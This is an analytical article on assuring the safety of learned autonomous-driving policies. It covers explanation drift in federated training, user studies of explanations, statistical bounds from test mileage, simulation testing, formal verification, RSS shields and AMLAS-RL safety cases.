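The car on ice relies more on the gap than the others do, and it may be right to. If three cars on dry roads give the gap 33% of the weight and the car on ice gives it 60%, the median is 33%, and alignment pulls the surrogate for the car on ice towards that figure. If that car then crashed because snow covered its distance sensor, the aligned explanation would understate how much the policy depended on the sensor. A drift index cannot distinguish this case from a broken explanation, because both raise the index.

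A better approach is to generate explanations on both cars for the same driving states, using the same records for comparison, and check whether the explanations still differ.

| Policies in the two cars | Disagreement on the common states | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | Disappears | The cars' own records differ, and both original explanations may be correct |
| Identical | Remains | A fault in one car's explanation software or copy of the policy, or too few random samples |
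| Different after local training | Remains | The cars have learned to use different inputs |

Only the second row clearly indicates a fault. In the third, both explanations may be faithful, so driving tests in each car's own conditions are needed to find out whether either policy is unsafe. Agreement between explanations is also little evidence of safety, because a policy that brakes half as hard as it should would show no drift.

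A manufacturer that still wants a common reference could compute one for each type of road and weather, and keep each car's unaligned explanation alongside it. An investigator could then see, for example, what is normal for cars on ice and how a particular car differed.

### Training readable rules instead

The alternative is to train a model that people can understand from the start. *Federated Learning of Explainable AI Models in 6G Systems* (Renda, Ducange and colleagues, 2022) proposes this for vehicle networks under the name FED-XAI. The models predict how well a network service will work for its user, rather than control a vehicle. Remotely operated driving is one of the applications that motivated the proposal.

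The approach builds on *fuzzy rules* of a type called Takagi–Sugeno–Kang. Each rule has a condition in words and a simple formula, and several rules can apply partly at once. A braking policy might contain these two:

- If the gap is short, brake at $0.6\,c$.
- If the gap is long, brake at $0.2\,c$.

Suppose a gap of 10 m counts as fully short, one of 30 m as fully long, and any gap in between as partly each. At 20 m, both rules have equal weight. If the closing speed is 5 m/s, the rules give braking of 3.0 and 1.0 m/s², so the car brakes at the average, 2.0 m/s². The policy consists of these rules, so explaining it doesn't require a surrogate that could differ from it.

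Rules also suit federated training in one respect, because a server could average the formulas of rules with the same condition and keep a rule that only one car has learned, such as one for ice. Averaging a neural network's weights can destroy such a special case. But if two cars attach opposite formulas to the same condition, the average can be as bad as in the example of two cars that passed an obstacle on different sides. Rule sets also become harder to read as the number of inputs grows. With three terms for each of the eight numbers in the motorway study's braking state, there are $3^8=6{,}561$ possible conditions.

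The baseline that scored 0.449 accuracy in the MNIST table is a neural network whose last layer is linear in a few interpretable units, although Wasif and colleagues call it Fed-XAI. Its score therefore does not show how well fuzzy rules perform. Recognising digits from 784 pixels is also a poor test for rules about gaps and speeds. A fair comparison would train fuzzy rules and a neural network on the same braking task, but nobody seems to have published one.

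### What people learn from explanations

An explanation can be faithful and still not help people. Experiments with people measure three different things: whether they say they trust or like the system, whether they understand it, and, most important for safety, whether they rely on it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

Suppose an adviser is right in 700 of 1,000 cases. One group of users accepts 95% of the right advice and 80% of the wrong advice, which makes 725 good decisions. A second group accepts 90% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice, which makes 840. The first group makes fewer good decisions, even though it follows the adviser more often and would probably report more trust. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, note that merely showing an explanation can lead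 people to trust advice blindly.

| Experiment | People | Measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amitai and colleagues, separate groups | 115 | Understanding: correct judgements of a driving agent's priorities | 64% with outcome clips and reward bars, 45% with bars, 42% with outcome clips, 31% with a plain summary |
| Amitai and colleagues, same people throughout | 49 | The same | 63% with both, 48% with bars, 40% with outcome clips |
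| Silva and colleagues, three formats | 30 | Reliance: share of wrong advice accepted | Lower with sentences than with highlighted images (p = 0.002) |
| Silva and colleagues, personalised | 60 | The same | Lower with balanced personalisation than with each person's preferred format (p = 0.02) or a random one (p = 0.03) |

Amitai and colleagues tested COViz, their tool for showing the outcome of an agent's second-best action, with participants recruited online. Participants watched agents drive on a simulated motorway and judged which of two goals each agent cared about more. The agents had learned to value speed, lane changes or the right-hand lane differently. Combining COViz with reward bars raised scores by about 20 percentage points in the first experiment and 15 to 23 in the second. Participants given either explanation alone scored no higher than 50%, which is what guessing would score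 if the questions had only two possible answers. Amitai and colleagues describe both explanations as better than random, which can only be true if participants had more than two answers to choose from.

People's opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to how well the explanations worked. In the first experiment, the group with the plain summary gave the fewest correct answers but the highest average satisfaction rating (5.4 out of 7), although the differences in satisfaction were not statistically significant. In the second, 53% of participants ranked the combination last, though they did best with it. A manufacturer that relied on satisfaction surveys could easily choose a less effective explanation.

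### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

Silva and colleagues come closest to measuring whether people know when to rely on a car. Participants directed a simulated car through a seven-by-seven-block city with hidden roadblocks. At every junction, an assistant recommended a direction and gave a reason in the form of a sentence, a highlighted image or a decision tree. About 30% of the recommendations were wrong.

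People accepted wrong advice less often with sentences than with highlighted images. The test statistic for all three formats ($\chi^2=12.23$ with 30 people) corresponds to an effect size, Kendall's $W$, of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the format mattered but was not the main factor. Decision trees took longer to read but led to fewer mistakes in a row, perhaps because people could see where they had misread the assistant. People did not reliably do best with the format they preferred.

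In the second experiment, software chose the format for each person. It counted how often each person disliked a format and how often they made mistakes with it, and a neural network predicted the person's next turn. If a mistake seemed likely, the software favoured formats that had worked for that person. Otherwise it favoured the ones they liked. When the software followed only their preferences, participants gave more positive feedback during the drive but also accepted more wrong advice. Balanced personalisation, which considered both preferences and mistakes, did not differ significantly from always using sentences. However, each participant compared it with only one of four alternatives. If the groups were equal, about 15 people compared it with sentences, too few to show that the two work equally well.

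The experiments provide less evidence about explanations of a real policy. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, taught participants to recognise certain clues, such as a mention of the weather, and planted these clues in the wrong explanations. An explanation of a policy that has learned to brake too late contains no such clue. The car also waited at each junction for a decision, and a wrong turn only caused a delay. According to *Safety Implications*, a person who has to take over from an automated car usually has a few seconds, which leaves little time to read a decision tree.

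Explanations may therefore do more good before a drive than during one. Huang and colleagues (2018), cited by Amitai and colleagues, proposed building appropriate trust by showing people *critical states*, the moments when the choice of action matters most. A supervisor who has seen how the policy handles such moments might know in advance when to be ready to take over. Choosing the moments is difficult here too. When Amitai and colleagues picked states by the difference in $Q$ between actions, the agent returned to its path so quickly after one forced action that the clips with and without that action looked almost the same. They instead chose states by the value of the situation seven steps later.

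A direct test would show one group critical states and another group ordinary driving, then seat both in a simulator with a brake pedal. The policy would need to have known faults. Researchers would count how often people failed to brake when the policy was about to crash and how often they braked when it was driving safely. They could also collect trust ratings to see whether these predict either number.

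## Testing and verifying the trained policy

A policy can cause a collision even if every explanation of its decisions is faithful. Testing measures how often collisions happen. Formal verification attempts to prove that they cannot happen in a mathematical model of the car and the road. If the policy still chooses an unsafe action, a shield overrides it.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a policy collides in a share $p$ of all scenarios. The chance that $n$ independent scenarios all end without a collision is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the collision rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

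$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from $\ln 20\approx3.0$. A policy with a higher collision rate would have less than a 5% chance of completing the same testing without a collision.

Zhang and colleagues write that a driving policy needs a no-collision rate of at least 99.95% in validation before it is ready to implement. That allows a collision rate of 0.05%, so supporting it takes $3/0.0005=6{,}000$ scenarios without a collision. Their tests of SecApp covered more than 50,000 scenarios and gave a no-collision rate reported as 100.0%. If there were no collisions, the upper bound on the collision rate is 0.006%, well below the 0.05% allowed. But 99.95% also rounds to 100.0%, so there could have been up to about 25 collisions. The upper bound would then be 0.07%, and the policy would miss the threshold. The results support 99.95% only if there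 were 16 collisions or fewer. Other rates in the same results have two decimals, so 100.0% may well mean there were no collisions, but reporting the number would have removed the doubt.

The formula also assumes that the scenarios are independent. If a simulator made 50,000 scenarios by slightly varying 500 recorded traffic situations, a weakness tied to one situation might show up in all 100 of its variants or in none. In the worst case, the test is equivalent to 500 independent scenarios, and the bound is 0.6%.

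To convert a collision rate per scenario into a rate per mile, testers need to know how often the scenario occurs. If a policy collides in 0.05% of emergency stops, it has 50 such collisions per 100 million miles when emergency stops occur every 1,000 miles, but 500 when they occur every 100 miles.

### How many miles are enough

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same arithmetic to road testing. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving fleet does no worse, its cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a single death. That would take 12.5 years for a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require observing 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars about 400 years. The first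 row below gives their mileage figures, and the figures in the other two rows come from applying their formulas to the human rates listed there.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles to show a rate no higher | Miles to measure that rate to within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |

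By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. In March, Waymo put its pace at over 4 million miles a week, so it presumably passed 275 million miles, the smallest of the figures for deaths, in early July. That distance is enough only if there were no deaths. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Waymo does not yet report fatal crashes separately because, it says, it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

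The evidence is strong for less extreme outcomes. Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, while human drivers would have been in about 58 over the same distance in the same areas. For crashes with any injury, Waymo's rate was 0.67 per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers.

These comparisons depend heavily on where the driving happened. Waymo's figures cover surface streets in five areas without appreciable snowfall, and the human rates come from the same areas, weighted by where Waymo drives. Kalra and Paddock's national figure of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles is not directly comparable with Waymo's 67 injury crashes, because it counts injuries rather than crashes and includes motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile. Using it would make Waymo look only slightly better than human drivers.

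Results also vary between cities. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) studied about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles and found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would report to the police than human drivers had. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin sample was small, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* counts only 64 driverless crashes across the four cities studied.

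A statistical bound holds only for the mix of conditions tested. Suppose a policy never crashes on dry roads but crashes in 1% of scenarios on ice. Testing it in 6,000 dry scenarios would produce no crashes and suggest a crash rate below 0.05%. In a region where a fifth of scenarios involve ice, however, it would crash in 0.2% of all scenarios, four times that bound.

### When the software changes during the test

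The mileage argument also assumes that the system stays the same, as Lorenzo Strigini points out in a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). Waymo pools the crashes of all its software releases because splitting them would leave too few miles per release. The pooled data give a fair picture of the service so far, but anyone assessing the newest release needs some reason to believe that it is no worse than the earlier ones.

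Other evidence can reduce the mileage. Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, used *conservative Bayesian inference*. Before road testing, an assessor states a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. The method then assumes the least favourable set of beliefs that fits this statement, in which the other 10% sits just above the human rate. If $\theta$ is the prior confidence that the rate is at most $\varepsilon$, reaching 95% confidence that it is at most $p$ takes

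$$n=\frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{19\,(1-\theta)}{\theta}$$

failure-free miles. With $\theta=0.9$, that is 76 million instead of 275 million. With $\theta=0.5$, it is 300 million, so weak prior confidence does not help at all.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests using such a model for new software versions too. The assessor then has to justify the 90%, and good results with earlier versions only partly justify it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) suggests using other forms of verification to support such a figure.

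### Finding rare failures faster in simulation

A simulator can produce miles easily, but random testing still wastes most of them. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines the crash rate as the probability of a crash when other road users behave as they do in natural traffic. The simplest estimate is the share of random simulated drives that end in a crash. Suppose the car ahead brakes very hard in one of 10,000 encounters, and the policy collides in 2% of those and in no other encounters. The crash rate is then 2 in a million, and measuring it to within 20% takes 48 million simulated encounters.

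*Importance sampling* makes dangerous events more common in the simulation and then corrects for this. Each run gets a weight equal to its probability in natural traffic, $p(x)$, divided by its probability in the altered simulation, $\tilde p(x)$. The estimate from $n$ runs is

$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb 1[\text{crash in }x_i]\,\frac{p(x_i)}{\tilde p(x_i)} .$$

If the simulator makes the car ahead brake hard in half of all runs, each run with hard braking has a weight of $0.0001/0.5=0.0002$. In 10,000 runs, about 5,000 include hard braking and about 100 of these end in a crash. The estimate is $100\times0.0002/10{,}000$, which is again 2 in a million. About 9,600 runs now give the same precision as 48 million did before.

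The method works this well only if the designers know which situations lead to failures. Suppose the policy also crashes in 1 of 100,000 encounters with ordinary braking, for an unforeseen reason. The true crash rate is then 12 in a million. The altered simulation contains only about 5,000 ordinary encounters, so there is a 95% chance that this failure never appears. If it doesn't, the estimate stays near 2 in a million, a sixth of the true rate, with narrow error bars that make it seem accurate.

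*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes a partial remedy, which is to find the most likely scenario in each dangerous region and sample around each one. Earlier versions of this idea handled simple lane changes and car following. The 2024 paper on adaptive testing uses reinforcement learning to generate the test environment and concentrates the training on the moments that matter for safety.

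*Adversarial* testing searches for failures without tracking how likely they are. He, Huang and Lv (2024), in *Toward Trustworthy Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained an adversary to distort a driving policy's observations, within a set limit, so that its actions changed as much as possible. In simulated motorway traffic, collisions rose by 359%, 583% and 1,379% for policies from three standard algorithms, but by only 6% for a policy already trained against distorted observations. Lohrasbi (2025), in *Safety and Security of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, attacked a cruise-control policy by making dangerous situations look safe to it, which significantly impaired its driving. Such attacks help developers find what to fix, but they don't provide a crash rate, because nobody knows how often a real sensor would make these worst-case errors.

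Past crashes are another source of hard tests. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system in place of each driver. The system avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful evidence about deaths, which road miles can hardly provide yet. But humans caused the crashes in the sample, often by speeding or drinking, and a learned policy may fail in ways that no human crash record contains.

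### How close the simulation is to the road

Zhang and colleagues compared following distances in their digital twin with those in real-world tests and called the gap minimal. This is a sensible first check, but close agreement in ordinary driving is weak evidence for a claim about emergencies. Suppose the simulator lets cars brake at 8 m/s² on a wet road where real tyres allow only 5 m/s². Following distances in ordinary driving could still match, but a car travelling at 30 m/s would need 56 m to stop in the simulation and 90 m on the road.

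A small mismatch between simulation and the road is enough to undermine a strict safety claim. The *total variation distance* is the largest difference, over all events, between an event's probability in simulation and its probability on the road. If it is 0.01, a policy that collides in 0.05% of simulated scenarios could collide in up to 1.05% of real ones, so simulation alone cannot support a claim that the policy avoids collisions in 99.95% of real scenarios.

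Developers cannot measure the difference between simulated and real traffic for whole scenes, so they need tests that check the claim about the policy more directly. They can repeat some simulated emergency stops on a test track, with a soft dummy as the car ahead, and compare the gaps left between the car and the dummy. If the real car regularly stops 2 m closer to the dummy than the simulated one, they can correct the simulator or require an extra 2 m of gap in every simulated test.

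### Proving that a policy cannot reach a collision

*Reachability analysis* checks sets of states instead of single test runs. The verifier starts with a range of gaps and closing speeds, computes a set that contains every state the car could be in one step later, and then repeats this from the new set. If none of these sets contains a collision, no starting point in the range leads to one.

For example, a linear policy brakes at $0.5\,c-0.1\,(d-20)$ m/s², where the gap $d$ is between 20 and 22 m and the closing speed $c$ is between 4 and 5 m/s. The car ahead keeps a constant speed. Over these ranges, the policy brakes at 1.8 to 2.5 m/s². After 0.1 seconds, the gap is between 19.5 and 21.6 m. The verifier calculates the new range of closing speeds by subtracting the speed lost under the strongest braking from the lowest closing speed, and the speed lost under the weakest braking from the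 highest, which gives 3.75 to 4.82 m/s.

That range is slightly too wide. The strongest braking happens at the highest closing speed, not the lowest, and the true range is 3.80 to 4.77 m/s. The error is on the safe side, because the computed set contains every state that can occur. But the error grows with each step, and the set may eventually include collisions that cannot happen. Finding a collision in the set therefore does not prove that the policy is unsafe. The verifier can split the starting range into smaller boxes and try again, but this takes more computing time. For a neural network, the verifier has to pass such ranges through every layer, and each layer adds some error.

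The analysis would normally cover only a limited number of steps. It can stop early if the new set lies entirely within states it has already covered, because no new states can appear later. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) reports this result for adaptive cruise control, a task much like the braking example. Its method, ReachECO, verifies a learned controller and repairs it where the verification fails. Every run reached such a closed set within the limit of 200 steps, which certifies safety for an unlimited time. The repairs were concentrated near the *losing set*, the states from which no action can prevent a collision. For a car that can brake at 12 m/s² behind one at constant speed, these are the states with $d<c^2/24$. At one setting, verification and repair took 163 seconds. This fell to 29 seconds when the method learned the losing set as it went along,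 and to 11 seconds when it started with part of the set.

No number of tests could replace these guarantees, but the guarantees apply only to the equations in the verifier. If the real brakes respond 0.2 seconds late or the sensor misreads the gap, the proof covers the car only if the verifier's ranges included those errors. Ranges are also much easier to state for eight numbers than for a camera image, because nobody can write down which combinations of pixels show a road.

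### Barrier functions

A *barrier certificate* avoids computing where the car goes. It is a function $h$ that is positive in a set of safe states and zero on the edge of that set. If the policy never lets $h$ fall below zero, a car that starts safe stays safe. For a car behind one at constant speed, a natural choice is the gap minus the distance needed to lose the closing speed at full braking $b$:

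$$h=d-\frac{c^2}{2b}.$$

The usual condition is that $h$ may shrink only slowly when it is small, $\dot h\ge-\alpha h$. With braking $u$, the gap changes at the rate $-c$ and the closing speed at the rate $-u$, so $\dot h=-c\,(1-u/b)$. The condition then becomes a minimum for the braking:

$$u\;\ge\;b\,\Big(1-\frac{\alpha h}{c}\Big).$$

With $b=6$ m/s², $\alpha=0.5$ per second and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the car does not need to brake at a gap of 30 m, but it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more at 20 m and at 5.5 m/s² or more at 10 m.

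To certify a policy, a verifier has to check that the policy meets this minimum in every safe state. The linear policy fails at a gap of 1 m and a closing speed of 2 m/s, where it brakes at 2.9 m/s² and the condition requires 5 m/s². Yet the car would stop closing in with about 0.2 m to spare. As with reachability analysis, a failed check does not prove the policy unsafe, and the check might succeed with a different $h$ or $\alpha$. Finding a suitable function is the hard part for complicated driving tasks.

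The same inequality can correct the policy while it drives. The car follows the policy's choice if that choice meets the minimum braking requirement, and otherwise applies the minimum braking. When $h$ is used this way, it is called a *control barrier function*. Lohrasbi developed one that supervises throttle and brake together. It adjusts an unsafe action slightly instead of replacing it. During training, the policy receives a penalty for each correction, so it learns to need fewer corrections. In tests in a detailed simulator, this method improved safety under disturbances, attacks and risky manoeuvres.

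Many such filters solve a small optimisation problem at every step, which slows reachability analysis of the complete system. *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (2025) trains a neural network to imitate the filtered controller and computes the reachable set of the system with the network in control. It then enlarges this set to allow for the difference between the network and the filtered controller, so that the set also covers the original system.

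### Model checking a chain estimated from trials

If a policy is too complicated for either kind of proof, an assessor can verify a simplified description of its behaviour. The assessor sorts states into a few groups, runs the policy many times and counts how often the vehicle moves from one group to another. The result is a *Markov chain*, in which the next group depends only on the current one. A program called a *model checker* then calculates the probability of events such as a collision.

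Suppose a drive has two ongoing states, "normal" and "close". In each step, a car in the normal state becomes close with a probability of 0.02 and finishes the trip with 0.01. A car in the close state returns to normal with a probability of 0.6 and collides with 0.002. Otherwise, the car stays where it is. If $x_N$ and $x_C$ are the probabilities of an eventual collision from the two states, then

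$$0.03\,x_N=0.02\,x_C,\qquad 0.602\,x_C=0.6\,x_N+0.002 .$$

The solution is $x_C=0.99\%$ and $x_N=0.66\%$. A model checker such as PRISM solves the same kind of equations for chains with many more states. It can also analyze properties that involve time limits or how long the car spends in danger.

Model checking gives an exact answer for the chain, but the chain is estimated from trials. If the 0.002 comes from 10 collisions in 5,000 close steps, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.001 to 0.0037, so the collision probability per trip could be anywhere from 0.3% to 1.2%. Model checking cannot narrow this range without data from more trials.

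Grouping the states causes a subtler error. "Close" may include both a 10 m gap closing at 1 m/s and one closing at 8 m/s, so the chain averages a harmless state with a very dangerous one. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) describes a simulated vehicle that met its requirements in a chain estimated from 5,000 trials but failed two of those requirements in trials that began near an obstacle. An assessor should therefore compare the chain's predictions with trials that start in each of the dangerous states.

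### Shields and the safe following distance

A *shield* is a separate component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions, whatever the policy has learned. It needs rules for deciding which actions are unsafe, and *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a model proposed by Intel, supplies them. The simplest of these rules is the safe following distance.

The rule considers the worst case that a driver should reasonably expect. The car ahead, at speed $v_f$, suddenly brakes at its maximum rate $b_f$ and stops after $v_f^2/(2b_f)$. The car behind, at speed $v_r$, takes a time $\rho$ to respond and may still be accelerating at the rate $a$ in the meantime. It covers $v_r\rho+\tfrac12a\rho^2$ before it starts to brake and has by then reached the speed $v_r+a\rho$. It then brakes at a rate of at least $b_r$. The gap has to cover the difference between the two stopping distances:

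$$d_{\min}=v_r\rho+\tfrac12a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}.$$

Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, with $\rho=0.5$ s, $a=3$ m/s², $b_r=6$ m/s² and $b_f=8$ m/s². The car behind covers 15.4 m before braking and 82.7 m while braking. The car ahead covers 56.3 m while braking, so the safe distance is $15.4+82.7-56.3=41.8$ m.

The result depends on the assumed braking. If the car behind can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs a gap of 83 m. At 12 m/s², the strongest braking that the motorway study allows, it would need only about 5 m. (The formula gives even less, but it does not apply when the car behind brakes harder than the car in front, because the gap is then smallest while both cars are still moving.) Few road cars can brake at 12 m/s² on ordinary tyres, so a shield with that setting would permit dangerously short gaps.

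He and colleagues put an RSS shield on a learned driving policy that can accelerate, slow down, keep going, change lane to the left, or change lane to the right. They used a version of the RSS formula that also limits how abruptly braking begins. The shield sets the probability of accelerating to zero if the gap ahead is too short, and the probability of changing lane to zero if a car in the new lane is too close. It was active in both training and testing.

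The shielded policy had no collisions in simulated motorway traffic at three densities, with or without an adversary distorting its observations. It also completed every merge from a slip road, a task it had not trained on. The unshielded policies failed in 1% to 13% of merges when under attack. The merging test had 100 episodes, so by the rule of three the collision rate could be as high as 3%. The shielded policy had also trained against the adversary, so the results do not show how much of the improvement came from the shield.

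The shield is weaker than the formula suggests. The safe distance protects the car only if it brakes once the gap becomes too short, but the shield of He and colleagues only forbids accelerating, so the policy may still keep going. The shield also forbids slowing down when the car behind is too close. If cars are close by on all sides, the only action left is to keep going, even if the car ahead is braking. Even when braking is allowed, the policy can slow down only at a gentle 2 m/s². He and colleagues leave theoretical safety guarantees to future work.

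They also ran the policy on a small real vehicle in an 8 by 8 m laboratory space. All five trained copies kept the vehicle on a straight course when the adversary distorted its observations, while many of the other policies turned. The room had no obstacles, so this tested resistance to the attack, not collision avoidance.

If a shield prevents every collision, the lack of collisions does not show whether the policy underneath is excellent or relies on the shield ten times an hour. Developers should count how often the shield intervenes and also test the policy without it in simulation. Interventions are far more common than crashes, so their rate is easier to measure, and a sudden rise after an update is an early warning of a problem.

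### What federated training adds

Every round of federated training produces a new policy, and a clean test record applies only to the version tested. Testing all 2,000 rounds of the motorway study with 6,000 scenarios each would take 12 million scenarios. A manufacturer would more likely test only the versions it might release, but choosing the one with the best results can make it look safer than it is. Suppose 100 versions each collide in 0.05% of scenarios. By luck alone, about five of them will get through 6,000 scenarios without a collision. If the manufacturer releases one of those five, its clean record is much weaker evidence of safety than the formula implies. Testing the chosen version again on scenarios not used to choose it corrects this error.

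The tests also have to cover every participant's driving conditions. If the manufacturer divides 6,000 clean scenarios equally between ten kinds of road and weather, each kind gets 600, and the upper bound on the failure rate for each is 0.5% instead of 0.05%. To support a claim of at least 99.95% success for all ten kinds at once, with 95% confidence overall, the manufacturer needs about 10,600 clean scenarios for each kind, or 106,000 in total.

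Writing such a test set is difficult for a server that has never seen the participants' driving records. The cars could run the new policy in the background while the old one drives, and report how often the two disagree. Secure aggregation could add up these counts for each kind of road without revealing any one car's count. But a background test cannot show what would have happened had the new policy been in control, and a hostile car can report false counts. The server would still need its own simulated scenarios for conditions where the cars report many disagreements.

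Formal verification is easier to repeat after frequent updates than road testing, because a computer can do it. If verifying the braking policy took 163 seconds, the slowest of the cruise-control times above, checking all 2,000 rounds would take about 91 hours. If the server repairs the policy and then sends it out for another round, local training and averaging can undo the repair, so the final repair and proof have to come after the last aggregation. If the cars normalise their inputs separately, each car needs its own proof.

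Shields can stay outside the federated training, where no participant can weaken them with a false update. Their settings should differ between cars. Assuming that every car can brake at 6 m/s² is reasonable on a dry motorway but dangerous on ice. A shield can also limit the experience available for training, since a car that always receives help in time records few close calls.

Backdoors are the hardest case for ordinary testing. If a trigger occurs in one scenario in a million, 50,000 random scenarios have about a 5% chance of including it. Importance sampling does not help, because nobody knows which events to make more common. Reachability analysis can cover the trigger without anyone knowing what it is, if the analysis starts from every permitted combination of the eight braking inputs. No such complete set of inputs exists for a policy that drives from camera images, so a shield that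 measures the gap by radar would be more practical, provided that the attacker cannot also deceive the radar.

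## Building the safety argument and keeping it valid after updates

Someone has to argue that the results from filters, explanations and tests together justify putting the policy on the road. An *assurance case* is that argument in writing. It states claims about a system, presents evidence for them and explains why the evidence supports them. Engineers usually call an assurance case a *safety case* if its main claim is about safety.

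### Claims, evidence and the reasoning between them

Suppose a manufacturer claims that version 41 of its braking policy is acceptably safe for following other vehicles on dry motorways. That claim rests on narrower ones, for example that the policy collides in less than 0.05% of emergency stops. The evidence for this narrower claim might be 6,000 simulated stops without a collision. In its safety argument, the manufacturer has to explain why the simulated stops resemble real ones and why 6,000 are enough.

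Writing the argument down makes gaps easier to find. For example, if the 6,000 tests used version 40, they do not establish the claim about version 41, even if the tests are excellent and the claim is true.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides templates for such arguments. The templates use *Goal Structuring Notation*, a type of diagram in which claims branch into narrower claims until each one ends in a piece of evidence. Assumptions appear beside the claims that depend on them. The top claim in AMLAS is that the learned component meets its share of the vehicle's safety requirements in a defined environment. AMLAS assumes that those requirements are correct, so an argument about the braking policy can be flawless even if the vehicle's designers forgot a requirement. The safety case for the whole vehicle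 has to show that the requirements are correct.

AMLAS, developed at the University of York, mainly covers supervised learning from a fixed dataset. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, also from York, adapts it to reinforcement learning under the name AMLAS-RL.

### Six stages for a simulated delivery vehicle

The York researchers demonstrate AMLAS-RL on a small wheeled vehicle that carries goods to a goal. In each mission, the simulator places the vehicle, the goal, an obstacle and eight unsafe zones at random. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per timestep.

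1. *Safety scoping* defines the system, its environment and the requirements for the learned component. A hazard analysis led to three. The vehicle must reach the goal before its energy runs out with a probability of at least 0.6. It must spend at most 20 timesteps of a mission in unsafe zones, where the goods could suffer damage. The probability of a collision must be at most 0.1.
2. *Safety requirements* turns these into requirements that engineers can build and test. For a component that recognises pedestrians, this means choosing acceptable error rates. The delivery policy controls the whole vehicle, so its requirements stay the same. They apply to sequences of actions, because nobody can label a single wheel movement as safe or unsafe in advance.
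3. *Data management* would normally produce datasets. A reinforcement learner generates its own data, so this stage produces plans for training, internal testing and verification. A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers do not see it.
4. *Model learning* produces the policy. The developers used DDPG to train a network that turns 48 distance readings into two wheel speeds. The policy earned a reward for approaching the goal and lost 0.1 for each timestep in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. After 500 episodes of training, the developers ran 1,000 random trials.
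5. *Model verification* belongs to the separate team. It ran 500 random trials and another 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 m from the obstacle. It also ran 5,000 trials to estimate a Markov chain for a model checker.
6. *Model deployment* tests the policy as part of the complete system and logs its failures. The log has to keep the sequence of actions before a failure, because the last action may not be the one that caused it.

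The stages form a loop. In the trials near the obstacle, the vehicle missed two of its requirements, so the researchers recommended returning to stage 3 to revise the three plans. The policy never reached stage 6. The researchers suggested adding a shield if a later version fails in deployment.

The table shows all the results. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the number of trials.

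| | Developers, 1,000 random trials | Separate team, 500 random trials | Separate team, 250 trials near the obstacle | Model checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 60.2% (57–63%) | 60.8% (56–65%) | 57.6% (51–64%) | 60.4% |
| Collided | 7.56% (6–9%) | 5.4% (4–8%) | 7.6% (5–12%) | 5.8% |
| Average timesteps in unsafe zones | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |

### What the trials establish

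The developers passed the policy on because its results met all three requirements. But a success rate of 60.2% in 1,000 trials does not show that the true rate is at least 60%. A policy with a true rate of 59% would do at least this well in about 23% of such tests. The developers would have needed about 626 successes, rather than 602, for 95% confidence. If the true rate is 60.2%, they would need about 160,000 trials to show that it is above 60%.

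The model checker's figure of 60.4% does not settle the question either, because it comes from a chain estimated from 5,000 trials. Even a direct count of that many trials would leave a range of about 59 to 62%.

The failure near the obstacle is just as uncertain, because chance could easily produce a drop from 60.8% to 57.6% in so few trials. Going back was still right, because a safety case has to show that the requirement is met, and 57.6% cannot show that. The collision rate near the obstacle deserved the same caution. The researchers do not count it as a failure, but its range of 5 to 12% includes values above the 10% limit. The evidence that collisions stay below 10% is fairly strong in the random trials, but 7.56% of 1,000 trials would be 75.6 collisions, so either the number of trials or the percentage must be wrong.

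The requirement limits every mission to 20 timesteps in unsafe zones, but the researchers report averages, which can hide violations. If 80% of missions spend 5 timesteps in unsafe zones and 20% spend 60, the average is 16, but one mission in five breaks the limit. An average above 20 does prove that at least one mission broke it, so the 23.48 near the obstacle is a failure. To show compliance, the developers would have to report the share of missions over 20 timesteps. Training also didn't penalize breaking the limit itself. The reward subtracts 0.1 for every unsafe timestep, so one mission with 40 and another with none receive the same total penalty as two missions with 20 each.

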